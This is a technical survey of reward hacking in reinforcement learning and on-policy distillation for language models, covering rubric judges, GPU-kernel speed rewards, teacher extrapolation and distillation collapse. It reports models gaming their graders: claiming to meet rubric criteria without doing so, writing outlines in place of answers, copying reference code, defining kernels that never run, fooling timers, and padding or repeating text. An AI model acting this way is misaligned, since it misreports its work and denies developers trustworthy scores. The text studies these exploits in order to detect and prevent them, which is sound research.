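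*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the judge used in training wrongly credits an answer with meeting a rubric criterion. The team trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge or a strong one. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three leading models graded the same answers with the same rubrics. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members reject. Because the panel has to be unanimous, the rate probably understates the problem.

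| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the panel judged that most of what the model was newly credited for was missing from its responses. Scores on an outside medical benchmark support this. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

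The two judges made similar mistakes in similar proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge gave credit for a criterion that had several parts when the answer met only some of them. In another 35%, it gave credit for something the answer at most implied. In the rest, the answer touched on the right topic but didn't make the required claim.

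A stronger judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. Even with the strong judge, graders using the rubrics preferred the trained model, while graders without them preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics in these experiments only awarded points for desired content, so a false statement lowered the score only if it displaced something the rubric rewarded.

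*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) reports an extreme case of this. It compared two ways of preparing a model for training on rubric rewards, both using a teacher that could see the rubric. In the first, the teacher wrote full answers and the student imitated them. In the second, the student learned from the teacher by on-policy distillation. Both students then trained against the same judge.

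After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on science questions, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first student's answers for describing their own correctness or compliance. When one task asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the first student claimed that it had presented the derivation, that its response was at least 7,000 words long, and that it met the criteria. It received full marks, while the second student, which wrote out actual formulas, received 0.648.

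The team then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to ignore such claims and to quote the text that satisfied each criterion. The first student's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Since the other answers kept their scores, the flagged answers lost an average of about 0.57 each. The original scores had also stopped being useful for training, because all eight of the student's answers received full marks on 41% of prompts, whether they were real answers or empty ones.

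The search flagged only 1.7% of the second student's answers, and that student's score barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. This comparison is imperfect because the stricter grading applied only to flagged answers, so it hardly affected the second student. But a different judge that required evidence graded every answer on separate test questions, and the second method did better in every comparison.

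Wang and colleagues suspect that the student picked up the trick from the teacher's answers. They had told the teacher to maximise its rubric score, and its answers may have mixed claims of compliance with real content. The student learned both, and reinforcement learning strengthened the claims, which were easier to produce. In a second run without that instruction, the student learned a different exploit, which was to write an outline of an answer. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the performance implications, and again received full marks. Regrading lowered that run's average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

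Other, less blatant exploits include flattery, self-praise and padding, all listed in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The paper also offers a test environment in which researchers plant a known bias in the judge and study how a model learns to exploit it during training.

Developers can check for exploitation during training by having a stronger judge grade the same answers as the judge used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) looks for the point at which the two judges' scores diverge. If one judge is always too generous by the same amount, that can't make its scores rise while the other judge's scores fall. The method misses errors that both judges make, and Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that strong and weak judges make many of the same errors.

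Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal for when to stop training that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric provided, and they measure how much less likely it is to produce those same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's requirements without being given them. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The training judge's score couldn't be used to decide when to stop, because it kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

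### Wrong and weak references

A reference can also be wrong, even when the scorer works correctly. Suppose 5% of the answers in an answer key are wrong, and a judge compares the student's answers with the key perfectly. A student that is always right scores 95% and can raise its score only by learning the key's errors, reaching 100% if it reproduces them all.

Judges may not detect that a reference is wrong. In the *ExpRL* tests, the four-billion-parameter judge had an error rate on mathematics of 39.2% with no reference and 50.4% with a wrong one. The larger judges were equally affected.

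Demonstrations can distort a learned reward in the same way. Ibarz and colleagues generated extra comparisons automatically by always marking a human demonstration as better than a clip of the agent's early play. This helped in three games where exploration is difficult. It hurt in Breakout, because the automatic labels ranked the demonstrations higher even though the demonstrators never used the strong tactic of tunnelling behind the wall of bricks.

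A merely weak reference causes a different problem because it is too easy to beat. On the news dataset where readers preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary, an ordinary model trained by imitation also beat the references, while copying extensively from the articles. Stiennon and colleagues trained on Reddit posts instead, where simple copying does badly.

### Speed relative to reference code

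Running time seems a much safer score than a judge's opinion. A computer can measure it exactly, it has a meaningful zero, and a faster program is better if it gives the same results. Many developers have therefore trained models to write GPU kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics processors. The reference is ordinary code for the same calculation, usually written in PyTorch.

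Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, use the reward

R = C + C × min( T_ref / T, 3 )

where C is 1 if the program's results match the reference's and 0 otherwise, T_ref is the reference's running time and T is the new program's. A wrong program earns 0. A correct one that is twice as fast as the reference earns 3, and one that is three or more times as fast earns the maximum of 4. A copy of the reference earns 2, half the maximum, for no work at all. If the student's other attempts fail, the copy is by far its best answer and training will strongly favour it.

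*Kevin* (2025), which trained an earlier model for the same kind of task, reports the same problem. The model copied the reference, or wrote broken code that fell back on the reference when it failed. The developers then gave zero reward to any program that contained certain library names or commands. Such bans are easy to apply, but they also rule out legitimate programs that use the same commands, and they cover only tricks that somebody has already noticed.

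Liu and colleagues tested the released version of another model, AutoTriton, whose training gave no reward to programs without the marker that identifies a custom kernel. About 10% of its programs on one set of tasks were still invalid. Some of these contained the marker and defined a kernel but never called it. Liu and colleagues' own training environment therefore records which kernels run and counts a program as incorrect if none do.

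This kind of execution check doesn't show that the kernel does anything useful. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) identifies six kinds of invalid win. The check would catch some of them, such as calling the reference operation directly or never running the new kernel. It would miss others, such as using a custom kernel only to copy a result that the reference operation computed, or running the kernel and ignoring its output.

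Students can also earn most of the reward with valid programs that rewrite a trivial step, leave the slow part to the reference code and run about as fast as before. Liu and colleagues call this *lazy optimisation*. On a harder set of tasks, 30.6% of AutoTriton's programs were correct and at least as fast as the reference, but raising the threshold to 1.2 times the reference's speed cut that share to 9.2%. To counter lazy optimisation, the team added rewards based on a profile of where the running time goes. Their final model reached the 1.2 threshold on 31.6% of those tasks, compared with 28.6% for GPT-5.

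Models can exploit the timer itself. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write faster programs and found some that appeared to run 18 times as fast as the reference. The model had arranged the work in these programs so that the timer missed part of it, and their real speed had not changed. A cap on the reward, like the one in *Dr. Kernel*, limits how much a false measurement can distort training, but a false 18-fold speedup would still earn the maximum reward.

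Checks on correctness matter as much as checks on timing. Li and colleagues compared each program's output with the reference's on 1,000 random inputs, because they found the five used in earlier work insufficient. The faster program described earlier, which is wrong on one input in a thousand, passes five random tests 99.5% of the time and a thousand tests 37% of the time. A student that makes many attempts will therefore still sometimes get such a program through the stricter test. If random inputs never include the case the program gets wrong, adding more of them won't help.

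Very large gains are sometimes real. One reference program in Li and colleagues' tasks multiplied a diagonal matrix by another matrix using general matrix multiplication, so most of its multiplications were by zero. The model wrote a version that used one multiplication per entry and ran 64 times as fast. The size of a gain therefore doesn't show whether it came from a discovery or an exploit, and Li and colleagues report that finding the exploits often took careful human inspection.

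## Training a student past its teacher model

On-policy distillation gives the student a score for every token, and developers can turn that score into a reward for surpassing the teacher without using a judge, a rubric or a timer. They compare the teacher's probabilities with those of a reference policy, then reward the student for shifting its own probabilities away from the reference in the same direction as the teacher, but further.

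### Distillation as reward maximisation

On-policy distillation maximises the average of

log q(y) − log π(y)

over answers y that the student writes, where q is the teacher and π is the student. Now take any third policy π₀ and subtract log π₀(y) from both terms. The two changes cancel, so the quantity stays the same:

[ log q(y) − log π₀(y) ] − [ log π(y) − log π₀(y) ]

The second bracket averages to KL(π ‖ π₀), which leaves

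average of log( q(y) / π₀(y) ) − KL(π ‖ π₀)

This is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The proxy reward is the log-ratio reward, log(q/π₀), and β is 1, so the reward and penalty have equal weight. An answer twice as likely under the teacher as under π₀ gets a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, and one half as likely gets about −0.69.

Yang and colleagues, who set out this derivation in *Learning beyond Teacher* in February 2026, then changed the weights. They maximise

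λ × average of log( q(y) / π₀(y) ) − KL(π ‖ π₀)

and call the method generalized on-policy distillation. In ordinary distillation π₀ cancels, so it makes no difference which policy developers choose. With any other λ it does make a difference.

The usual factor exp(r/β) is now (q/π₀)^λ, so the best policy is

π(y) ∝ q(y)^λ × π₀(y)^(1 − λ)

The student stays at the reference policy when λ is 0, copies the teacher when λ is 1, and learns a mixture of the two for values in between. When λ is above 1, the exponent on π₀ is negative, so the target lies past the teacher, away from the reference policy. This is reward extrapolation, and Yang and colleagues call their version ExOPD.

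Suppose the teacher were the optimal policy from training π₀ with reinforcement learning on some reward r, with a KL penalty of weight β. The log-ratio of the teacher to π₀ would then equal r/β minus a constant for each prompt, and the extrapolated target would be the policy that the same training would have produced with the penalty weight reduced to β/λ. A λ of 1.25 would cut the weight by a fifth. That helps if the teacher could safely have been optimized further for its reward, but does harm if the teacher was already exploiting it. The equivalence is only loose in practice, because Yang and colleagues trained their teachers with no KL penalty.

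### Skills and errors under extrapolation

Suppose that at some point in a solution, the reference policy makes a good choice 30% of the time and the teacher makes it 60% of the time. The odds are 0.43 and 1.5, so the teacher's odds are 3.5 times the reference policy's. Extrapolation multiplies the reference odds by 3.5^λ instead. With λ at 1.25, the odds become 2.05, a probability of 67%.

Now suppose the teacher has also picked up an error, which it makes 1% of the time and the reference policy makes 0.1% of the time. The same calculation gives these targets:

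| | Reference policy | Teacher | λ = 1.25 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good choice | 30% | 60% | 67% | 74% | 84% |
| Error | 0.1% | 1% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 9.2% |

The formula does not distinguish the skill from the error. It gives the error a larger reward than the good choice, 2.30 against 0.69, because the error's probability grew tenfold while that of the good choice only doubled. If an answer has twenty places where the error can occur independently, the teacher makes it at least once in 18% of answers, and a student trained with λ at 1.5 does so in 47%.

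During training, each token gets its own credit, which *ErrOPD* (2026), a study of when students inherit their teachers' errors, writes as

log q − log π + (λ − 1)(log q − log π₀)

The first difference is the ordinary distillation signal. It disappears once the student matches the teacher, but the second difference remains, so training keeps changing the student. In the example with λ at 1.25, a student that has reached the teacher's 60% gets a reward of 0.17 for the good choice and −0.14 for the alternative. At 67%, both choices get about 0.06, so training no longer favours either.

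A token influences the tokens after it, so its credit should strictly include their log-ratios too, but developers usually leave these out. When λ is 1, this omission doesn't change the target, because a student that matches the teacher at every token also matches it on whole answers. When λ is above 1, extrapolating token by token leads to a somewhat different policy from extrapolating over whole answers, so the formula for whole answers only approximates actual training.

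### Results with extrapolation

Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make two teachers from Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. One trained on 57,000 hard mathematics problems and the other on 25,000 programming problems. They then distilled each teacher back into the original model for 50 steps, with the original model as π₀. They tested the mathematics models on four sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each problem.

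The original model averaged 15.4% and its teacher 46.0%. Plain distillation brought the student to 46.5%, and extrapolation with λ = 1.25 brought it to 48.0%. To check whether the teacher was undertrained, the team gave it another 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which raised its average to 46.9%. On programming, the teacher scored 61.2%, plain distillation 60.8% and extrapolation 62.1%.

Extrapolation also worked when one student learned from both teachers. The student scored 47.7% in mathematics and 62.0% in programming, higher than the specialist teacher in each field. A simpler method, which extrapolates the models' parameters without further training, did slightly better in programming, at 62.6%, but scored below the teacher in mathematics.

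These gains had side effects. Answers grew longer as λ rose, and extrapolated students wrote more than their teachers. Yang and colleagues suspect that the log-ratio reward is biased towards length. With λ at 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy could fall, which they attribute to the student favoring tokens with extreme log-ratios. In the terms of the worked example, those are the tokens whose probability grew by the largest factor, whether or not they are good.

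The check with 100 extra steps underestimates how much the teacher could still improve. The original mathematics teacher had trained for 500 steps, and one trained for 1,200 steps scored 51.9%, well above the extrapolated student's 48.0%. Extrapolating from this stronger teacher gave 52.2%, so the gain over the teacher shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3. Much of the original gain in mathematics may therefore have come from continuing the teacher's unfinished training. The gain in programming held up better, at 1.2 points. Yang and colleagues also chose 1.25 after comparing several values on the same test problems, which probably inflates its scores slightly.

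Other teams have since tested ExOPD. *REOPD* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a similar set-up and found that the student again beat its teacher in mathematics, scoring 47.5% against 46.0% with a λ of 1.25. In programming, the same λ gave 61.7%, below both plain distillation (62.6%) and the teacher (63.5%). The best fixed value for programming was 1.5, which reached 63.6%, so developers can't rely on a λ tuned on one kind of task to work for another.

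Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, tested five teacher-student pairs in which the teacher started out much stronger. With λ above 1, the student did better than under plain distillation in four pairs but never caught up with its teacher. In the fifth pair, the only one whose teacher (MiMo) came from a different model family, extrapolation lowered the student's average from 50.7% to 44.4%.

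### The reference policy for a larger teacher

When the teacher is the student's starting model after reinforcement learning, the log-ratio reflects what that training changed. When the teacher is a different, larger model, the log-ratio also reflects every other difference between the two models, including vocabulary, phrasing and knowledge that the student may be too small to hold.

Suppose the teacher, a large model, used a certain phrase 60% of the time both before and after its reinforcement learning, while the small student uses it 5% of the time. With the student as π₀ and λ at 1.25, the target for the phrase is 78%. The student would learn to use the phrase more often than the teacher does, even though the teacher's training never rewarded it. With the teacher's version from before reinforcement learning as π₀, the log-ratio is zero, and the target stays at 60%.

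Yang and colleagues call this change of reference *reward correction*. It is easier to see in another form of their objective:

(λ − 1) × average of log( q(y) / π₀(y) ) − KL(π ‖ q)

The penalty now keeps the student near the teacher whatever π₀ is, and π₀ affects only the bonus for going past the teacher. If π₀ is the teacher before reinforcement learning, the bonus rewards the changes that reinforcement learning made to the teacher.

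Yang and colleagues tested reward correction by distilling their four-billion-parameter teachers into a 1.7-billion-parameter student, and it consistently outperformed ExOPD with the student as the reference. But reward correction needs an earlier version of the teacher, which developers often can't get. Yang and colleagues didn't have one for their 30-billion-parameter teacher, so they used the student as π₀. Extrapolation still raised the 1.7-billion-parameter student's score to 25.4%, from 23.1% with plain distillation, and a four-billion-parameter student's score to 45.3%, from 42.6%. The teacher scored 59.7%, so in this setting extrapolation helped the students learn more from the teacher but not surpass it. Reward correction also takes more compute, because a second large model has to score every token.

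### Extrapolating where student and teacher agree

A single λ treats every token alike. Sun and colleagues instead give each token its own value,

λ_t = 1 + γ w_t

where γ is a budget between 0 and 1 that adjusts during training, and w_t is a weight that shrinks as student and teacher disagree about the token. With d = log q − log π, the weight is

w_t = exp( −(e^d − d − 1) / 0.007 )

Because the constant is small, the weight falls quickly as the teacher's probability for a token rises above the student's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the teacher gives it 0.51, the weight is 0.97. If the teacher gives it 0.55, the weight is 0.51, and at 0.60 it is 0.08. The ordinary distillation signal stays at full strength throughout, so the student still catches up with the teacher in the usual way. It extrapolates only where it has nearly caught up.

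The weight also fades once the student has moved slightly past the teacher, which limits how far an error can grow. With γ at its maximum of 1, the good choice in the earlier example would settle at about 67%, the same as with a fixed λ of 1.25, but the error would settle at about 1.2% instead of 1.8%.

REOPD scored 47.66% in mathematics, only slightly better than the fixed λ: the gain was 0.19 points, or about seven more correct answers out of 3,840. In programming it scored 63.45%, just below the teacher. Its practical advantage is that developers don't have to search for a good λ for each task. Compared with the best fixed λ for each of four settings, it did slightly better in three and slightly worse in one.

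Removing the weights lowered the mathematics score to 43.4%, below that of plain distillation. That version could apply a λ of up to 2 to every token, so the drop may be due to excessive extrapolation as much as to the loss of the weights. With the weights and a fixed γ of 0.25, the score was again 47.66%.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with the teacher is not evidence of correctness. If student and teacher both make the same error 1% of the time, the weight is 1, and extrapolation pushes the student towards making it more than 1% of the time. *D^2-OPD* (November 2026) addresses a related problem, how to control the direction of extrapolation separately from its distance.

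### Evidence from the finished output

Training needs evidence from outside the teacher and student models to separate skills from errors. This evidence is usually the result of the task, such as whether the final answer is right.

Researchers used this kind of evidence well before modern language models. Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, wanted a learner to improve on a poor reference policy in tasks that involve a chain of decisions, such as parsing a sentence. Their method, LOLS, works as follows:

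1. The learner makes its own decisions up to some point in the sentence.
2. It tries every action available there.
3. After each action, either the reference policy or the learner completes the parse.
4. The learner compares the finished parses with the correct one and learns which action led to the fewest errors.

Who completes the parse matters. If the reference policy always does, the learner never finds out how an action would work out with its own later decisions. If the learner always does, it gets no help from the reference. LOLS chooses between them at random, using the reference policy with probability m. Chang and colleagues proved that

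m × (L − L_ref) + (1 − m) × G < ε

where L is the learner's expected loss, L_ref is the reference policy's, and G adds up how much the learner could gain at each step by changing only that decision. The error term ε depends on how well the learner fits its training examples. When ε is small, a learner that is no better than its reference can't have much to gain from any single change. If it still has a lot to gain, then L must already be far below L_ref.

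They tested this on newspaper sentences with a reference policy that made the right move when it was obvious and otherwise guessed. With m at 0.5, the learner attached 90.2% of words correctly, against 87.1% when only the reference policy completed parses. With a reference policy that chose moves arbitrarily, the figures were 89.4% and 75.8%. When the reference policy was the best available, mixing lowered accuracy only slightly, from 90.7% to 90.5%. However, the guarantee covers only single changes, and the number of updates needed to reach a policy that no single change can improve may grow exponentially with the number of decisions. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) adapted the idea to language models and replaced the random mixing with a switch, so that training uses the reference policy's completions first and reinforcement learning later.

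### Reweighting the teacher by reward

A task reward can also enter the distillation target directly. Yu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation*, start from the objective

average of r(y) − β KL(π ‖ q)

This objective is the usual one for reinforcement learning, except that it penalises the student for moving away from the teacher. The best policy is proportional to q(y) exp(r(y)/β), where q is the teacher's distribution, r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Unlike ExOPD, this objective moves the student beyond the teacher in whatever direction increases the reward.

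Suppose the teacher makes the good choice 60% of the time and the error 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for the good choice and 0 for everything else. With β at 0.5, the target is 92% for the good choice and 0.2% for the error. Both changes are improvements, provided the reward is right.

Yu and colleagues prove that this target scores at least as well as the teacher on their objective, and strictly better if the reward varies among the teacher's answers. Copying the teacher incurs no penalty, so moving away from it improves the objective only if the added reward exceeds the penalty.

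The training method doesn't measure the reward, though. The teacher is the same model as the student, with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution. Both answer each question, and training treats the teacher's answer as the better one. SPIN uses its reference labels in much the same way, so here too the updates would cancel on average once the student matched the teacher. The proof describes a student that surpasses its teacher, but the training pairs contain no evidence that the student's answer is ever better. In tests on mathematics and tool use, the method had the best average among comparable methods, which is good evidence that it works as a way to learn from the extra information.

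### Following the teacher only where it helps

A better teacher can still lead a student to a wrong answer, because it may choose a step that it could complete but the student couldn't. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, tested this on 512 answers to mathematics problems by a student with 1.7 billion parameters. In each answer, they found the position where student and teacher disagreed most, replaced the student's token with the one the teacher preferred, and let the student finish. This turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%.

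*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the strongest teacher it tested was the least effective. A teacher's effectiveness depended on whether its token scores separated the student's correct answers from the incorrect ones.

Sabbaghi and colleagues weight each token that the teacher suggests by its *advantage*, which is how much writing that token changes the student's chance of success when the student finishes by itself. Suppose a student has a 40% chance of solving a problem from its current position. Token A would raise the chance to 55%, and token B would lower it to 20%. The teacher chooses A and B equally often because it can finish well from either, so copying the teacher would lower the student's chance to 37.5%. Weighting by advantage gives A a weight of 0.15 and B a weight of −0.20, so training favours A and discourages B.

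Measuring every advantage directly would require generating many new answers for each token, but the student's ordinary answers and their final scores are enough to estimate the objective without bias. When an answer scores better than the student's other attempts at the problem, training reinforces its tokens, especially those that the teacher also favours. When it scores worse, training discourages its tokens and promotes the alternatives that the teacher preferred.

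In an idealised analysis with exact advantages and small enough steps, such an update never lowers the student's expected reward. This holds even when the student is already as good as its teacher, so the teacher's performance doesn't limit the student's. But if the two models are identical, the teacher's probabilities add no information and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, so any further progress has to come from the task reward. The team also proves that adding a task reward to ordinary distillation gives no such guarantee, because the distillation term can still pull the student towards steps it can't complete.

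With a four-billion-parameter teacher, the student solved 35.0% of problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, compared with 32.6% at best for plain distillation and 22.3% for reinforcement learning alone. The student was still well short of its teacher, which scored 58.8% on the same problems in Fang and colleagues' tests, though it was allowed longer answers. Other results were mostly good, but on one set of 50 biology questions, a student taught by a copy of itself that could see the solution fell from 36% to 32%, while ordinary distillation from the same teacher raised it to 44%.

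Copying a teacher can also undo a student's progress. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) found that, on tasks where a model acts over many turns, a student may finish training better than its teacher but much weaker than it was partway through. A final score above the teacher's therefore doesn't show that distillation was still helping at the end. The paper proposes protecting the student's successful choices from guidance that would erode them.

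### Extrapolating the student's own progress

A student can extrapolate without a separate teacher by using its own recent improvement as the direction. *RISE* (Li, Yavuz and Joty, 2026) alternates between two steps. It first trains the model by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It then builds an artificial teacher by extrapolating from an earlier version of the model through the updated one, and distils that teacher into the model. When it extrapolates the output probabilities, the target has the same form as in ExOPD, with the updated model as q and the earlier version as π₀. λ starts at 1.2 and falls to 1 by the end of training.

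Because the artificial teacher moves ahead whenever the model improves, the student is never limited by a fixed teacher's ability. Across six mathematics benchmarks, RISE raised an eight-billion-parameter model to 62.7%, compared with 60.0% for reinforcement learning alone. A 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 50.2%, compared with 45.4%. The smaller model also became able to solve more problems. On the 2024 examination, the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose 9.6 points more than under reinforcement learning alone, while its average accuracy rose 6.3 points more.

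Extrapolation was safe only because the task reward set its direction. When Li and colleagues removed the reinforcement learning and extrapolated only the changes made by distillation, training collapsed within 60 steps. Accuracy on a standard mathematics benchmark fell to 2.4%, and answers ran on until they hit the length limit. When they removed the distillation and used the artificial teacher directly as the next model, training was stable but brought almost no improvement, and the larger model scored 60.3%.

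The longer a model has trained, the less far it can safely be extrapolated. Li and colleagues took checkpoints of the smaller model during reinforcement learning and extrapolated their parameters from the starting model. After 50 steps, a factor of 2 raised accuracy by 7.3 points. After 100 steps, the same factor lowered it by 15 points, and after 200 steps even a factor of 1.5 lowered it by 7.7 points. This fits the small gain that Yang and colleagues found with their longer-trained mathematics teacher, and it is a reason to reduce λ as training goes on.

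Fang and colleagues train a student using its own progress and a separate teacher, with no task reward. They found that student and teacher disagree about 3.5 times as strongly on tokens of style, such as formatting and linking phrases, as on mathematical tokens, so much of ordinary distillation goes into copying the teacher's style. Their method instead sets the strength of each update by how far the student has moved from its own pretrained version, and applies the update only where the teacher's signal points in the same direction.

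The method beat plain distillation by 7.8 to 10.4 points in all five teacher-student pairs. In one pair, an eight-billion-parameter student averaged 76.1% in mathematics, compared with 73.8% for its 30-billion-parameter teacher. The same student reached 65.7% with plain distillation and 67.0% with ExOPD. In another pair, when the team removed the teacher's check, training reinforced the student's own habits until every answer was at most 13 tokens long, and the student scored zero on all six benchmarks.

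## When a student learns its teacher's flaws

Extrapolation can amplify a teacher's errors, but plain distillation (λ = 1) also has problems, because a teacher only approximates what the developers want. A student that keeps moving closer to its teacher can get worse at the task, or find outputs that the teacher scores highly but would almost never generate.

### Teacher hacking

Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, and an ideal model gives answer A 60% of the time. The teacher learned from limited data and gives it 80% of the time. The student starts at 30% and moves towards the teacher:

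| Student gives A | KL(teacher ‖ student) | KL(ideal ‖ student) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.09 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.10 |

Up to 60%, the student approaches both the teacher and the ideal. After that, it gets closer to the teacher only by moving away from the ideal. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) call this *teacher hacking*. They say it occurs when the student's distance from the teacher falls during training while its distance from the target distribution rises. The student in the example still ends closer to the ideal than it began, so teacher hacking doesn't necessarily undo everything a student has learned.

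Unlike overfitting, teacher hacking doesn't show up in tests on new prompts, because the student keeps getting closer to its teacher there too.

Nobody can compute a student's distance from an ideal human writer, so Tiapkin and colleagues used a model in place of the writer. This oracle, which had three billion parameters, wrote summaries of news articles. A teacher with 800 million parameters and a student with 250 million both learned from some of these summaries. The teacher then wrote one summary for each of 200,000 articles, and the student learned from the teacher's token probabilities on those summaries.

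The student made 50 passes over this fixed set. On held-out articles, its distance from the teacher kept falling, while its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. The effect was modest, a change of about one unit in a distance of about 19.

When the teacher or the student wrote new summaries for every pass, both distances fell throughout. This doesn't prove that fresh data prevents teacher hacking, because in the two-answer example fresh data would still take the student to 80%. The students in the experiment may not have come close enough to their teacher for its remaining errors to matter.

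The student ended up further from the oracle when its training data was less varied. The team tested this by keeping the number of summaries constant but using a fifth of the articles, with five summaries for each. This hardly changed the training loss or the distance from the teacher. Reducing variety had almost no effect on a translation task, perhaps because its sentences were short and similar to begin with. Adding more summaries per article helped, and so did mixing in the student's own text. With 10% student text, the distance from the oracle levelled off instead of rising, and with 50% the problem disappeared. Stopping training after one to three passes also avoided it.

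Developers have no oracle in practice, but they may be able to detect teacher hacking from the student's distance from the teacher. On a log-log plot, this distance fell in a straight line with fresh data, but with fixed data it departed from that line at about the time teacher hacking began.

### A collapse that raised accuracy

On-policy distillation can go badly wrong even though it always trains on fresh text. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, studied one such case. The teacher was Qwen3-4B, and the student was a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, meaning one not yet trained to follow instructions. They trained the student for 100 rounds with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, then tested it on three years of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

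| | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Ran to the limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The student's accuracy rose and its training loss converged as smoothly as in a successful run, so a developer watching only those two metrics would not have noticed a problem.

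The cause of the collapse was visible before training began. Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's answers by the average signal the teacher gave their tokens, then split them into ten equal groups. In a teacher-student pair that trained successfully, the answers the teacher scored highest were more often correct and closer in length to the teacher's answers. In the pair that collapsed, hardly any answers were correct in any group, and the highest-scoring ones were the longest and most repetitive. One of them, answering a question about a woman's morning walk, consists almost entirely of "T 10" repeated 2,043 times.

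Training then made such answers common. To stop this, Cui and colleagues left every answer that ran to the limit out of the loss. Average accuracy on four sets of problems rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about a tenth of the answers contributed to training by then. The same change added 2.6 points with a 30-billion-parameter teacher but only 0.5 with an eight-billion-parameter one.

A student that had already been through supervised fine-tuning avoided the collapse and reached 16.4%. That student started out better, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from avoiding the collapse.

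### Why a good writer can be a poor grader

The teacher never wrote a severely repetitive answer in this experiment's tests, yet its scores favoured such answers. This is possible because the teacher uses the same probabilities differently when it writes and when it grades.

Suppose a teacher starts repeating a phrase in only one of every 10,000 answers, but after several repetitions gives each further token of the loop a probability of 0.99. A student writes a loop of 1,000 tokens. The logarithms of the teacher's probabilities are −9.2 for the first token and a total of −10.0 for the other 999, or about −19 altogether. For a sound solution of 300 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, the total is −107. The teacher therefore assigns this loop a far higher probability than that particular solution. The teacher still writes solutions almost every time because there are so many possible ones,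 and their probabilities add up.

The training signal also subtracts the student's own log-probability, which should correct the mistake at the start of the loop. If the student begins the loop with probability 0.01 and the teacher with probability 0.0001, the signal for that first token is log(0.0001/0.01), or −4.6. Student and teacher agree on the tokens inside the loop, so those tokens add almost nothing to the signal. But Cui and colleagues, like many developers, average the signal over all the tokens in an answer, which reduces −4.6 to −0.005 per token in a 1,000-token answer.

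*Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu et al., 2026) measured this agreement by taking loops a student had written, varying the number of repetitions, and comparing the two models' probabilities for the tokens that followed. Sixteen repetitions made the KL divergence 63 times smaller. When the teacher had to continue a loop the student had started, it kept repeating in 93% of cases. During training, the share of the student's answers containing loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%, and one answer repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

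Agreement with the teacher is thus poor evidence that a token is worth training on. When Yu and colleagues trained only on the 60% of positions where the models agreed most, accuracy rose from 6.9% to 7.2%. Training on the 20% where the models disagreed most raised it to 14.6%.

The training signal can also favor repetition outright. *Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same collapse in three other teacher-student pairs, where nearly all answers began reaching the length limit within about 30 steps. Repeated tokens then made up about 30% of the text and received an average signal four to nine times that of other tokens, so their total contribution was roughly two to four times that of the rest. Each update made repetition more common, which gave it more weight in the next update. Mixing complete, high-quality solutions into training and penalizing movement away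 from a reference policy together prevented the collapse.

A student can also exploit length without loops. If the first 200 tokens of an answer average a score of −0.5 and the student adds 1,800 tokens that score zero, the average improves to −0.05. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* describes this dilution and its opposite, in which a student learns to write a safe opening such as "We are given the problem" and then little else. Both raise the average score without improving the answer.

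*When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation for part of the collapse that Cui and colleagues saw. A model ends its answer by producing a special token, and the two models in this pair prefer different ones. The teacher gives the student's usual token a low probability, so training discourages it. The student can't easily switch to the teacher's token, because it initially produces that token with a probability of about one in a hundred billion. In the paper's own runs with the same pair, the student's probability of stopping at the end of an answer fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero.

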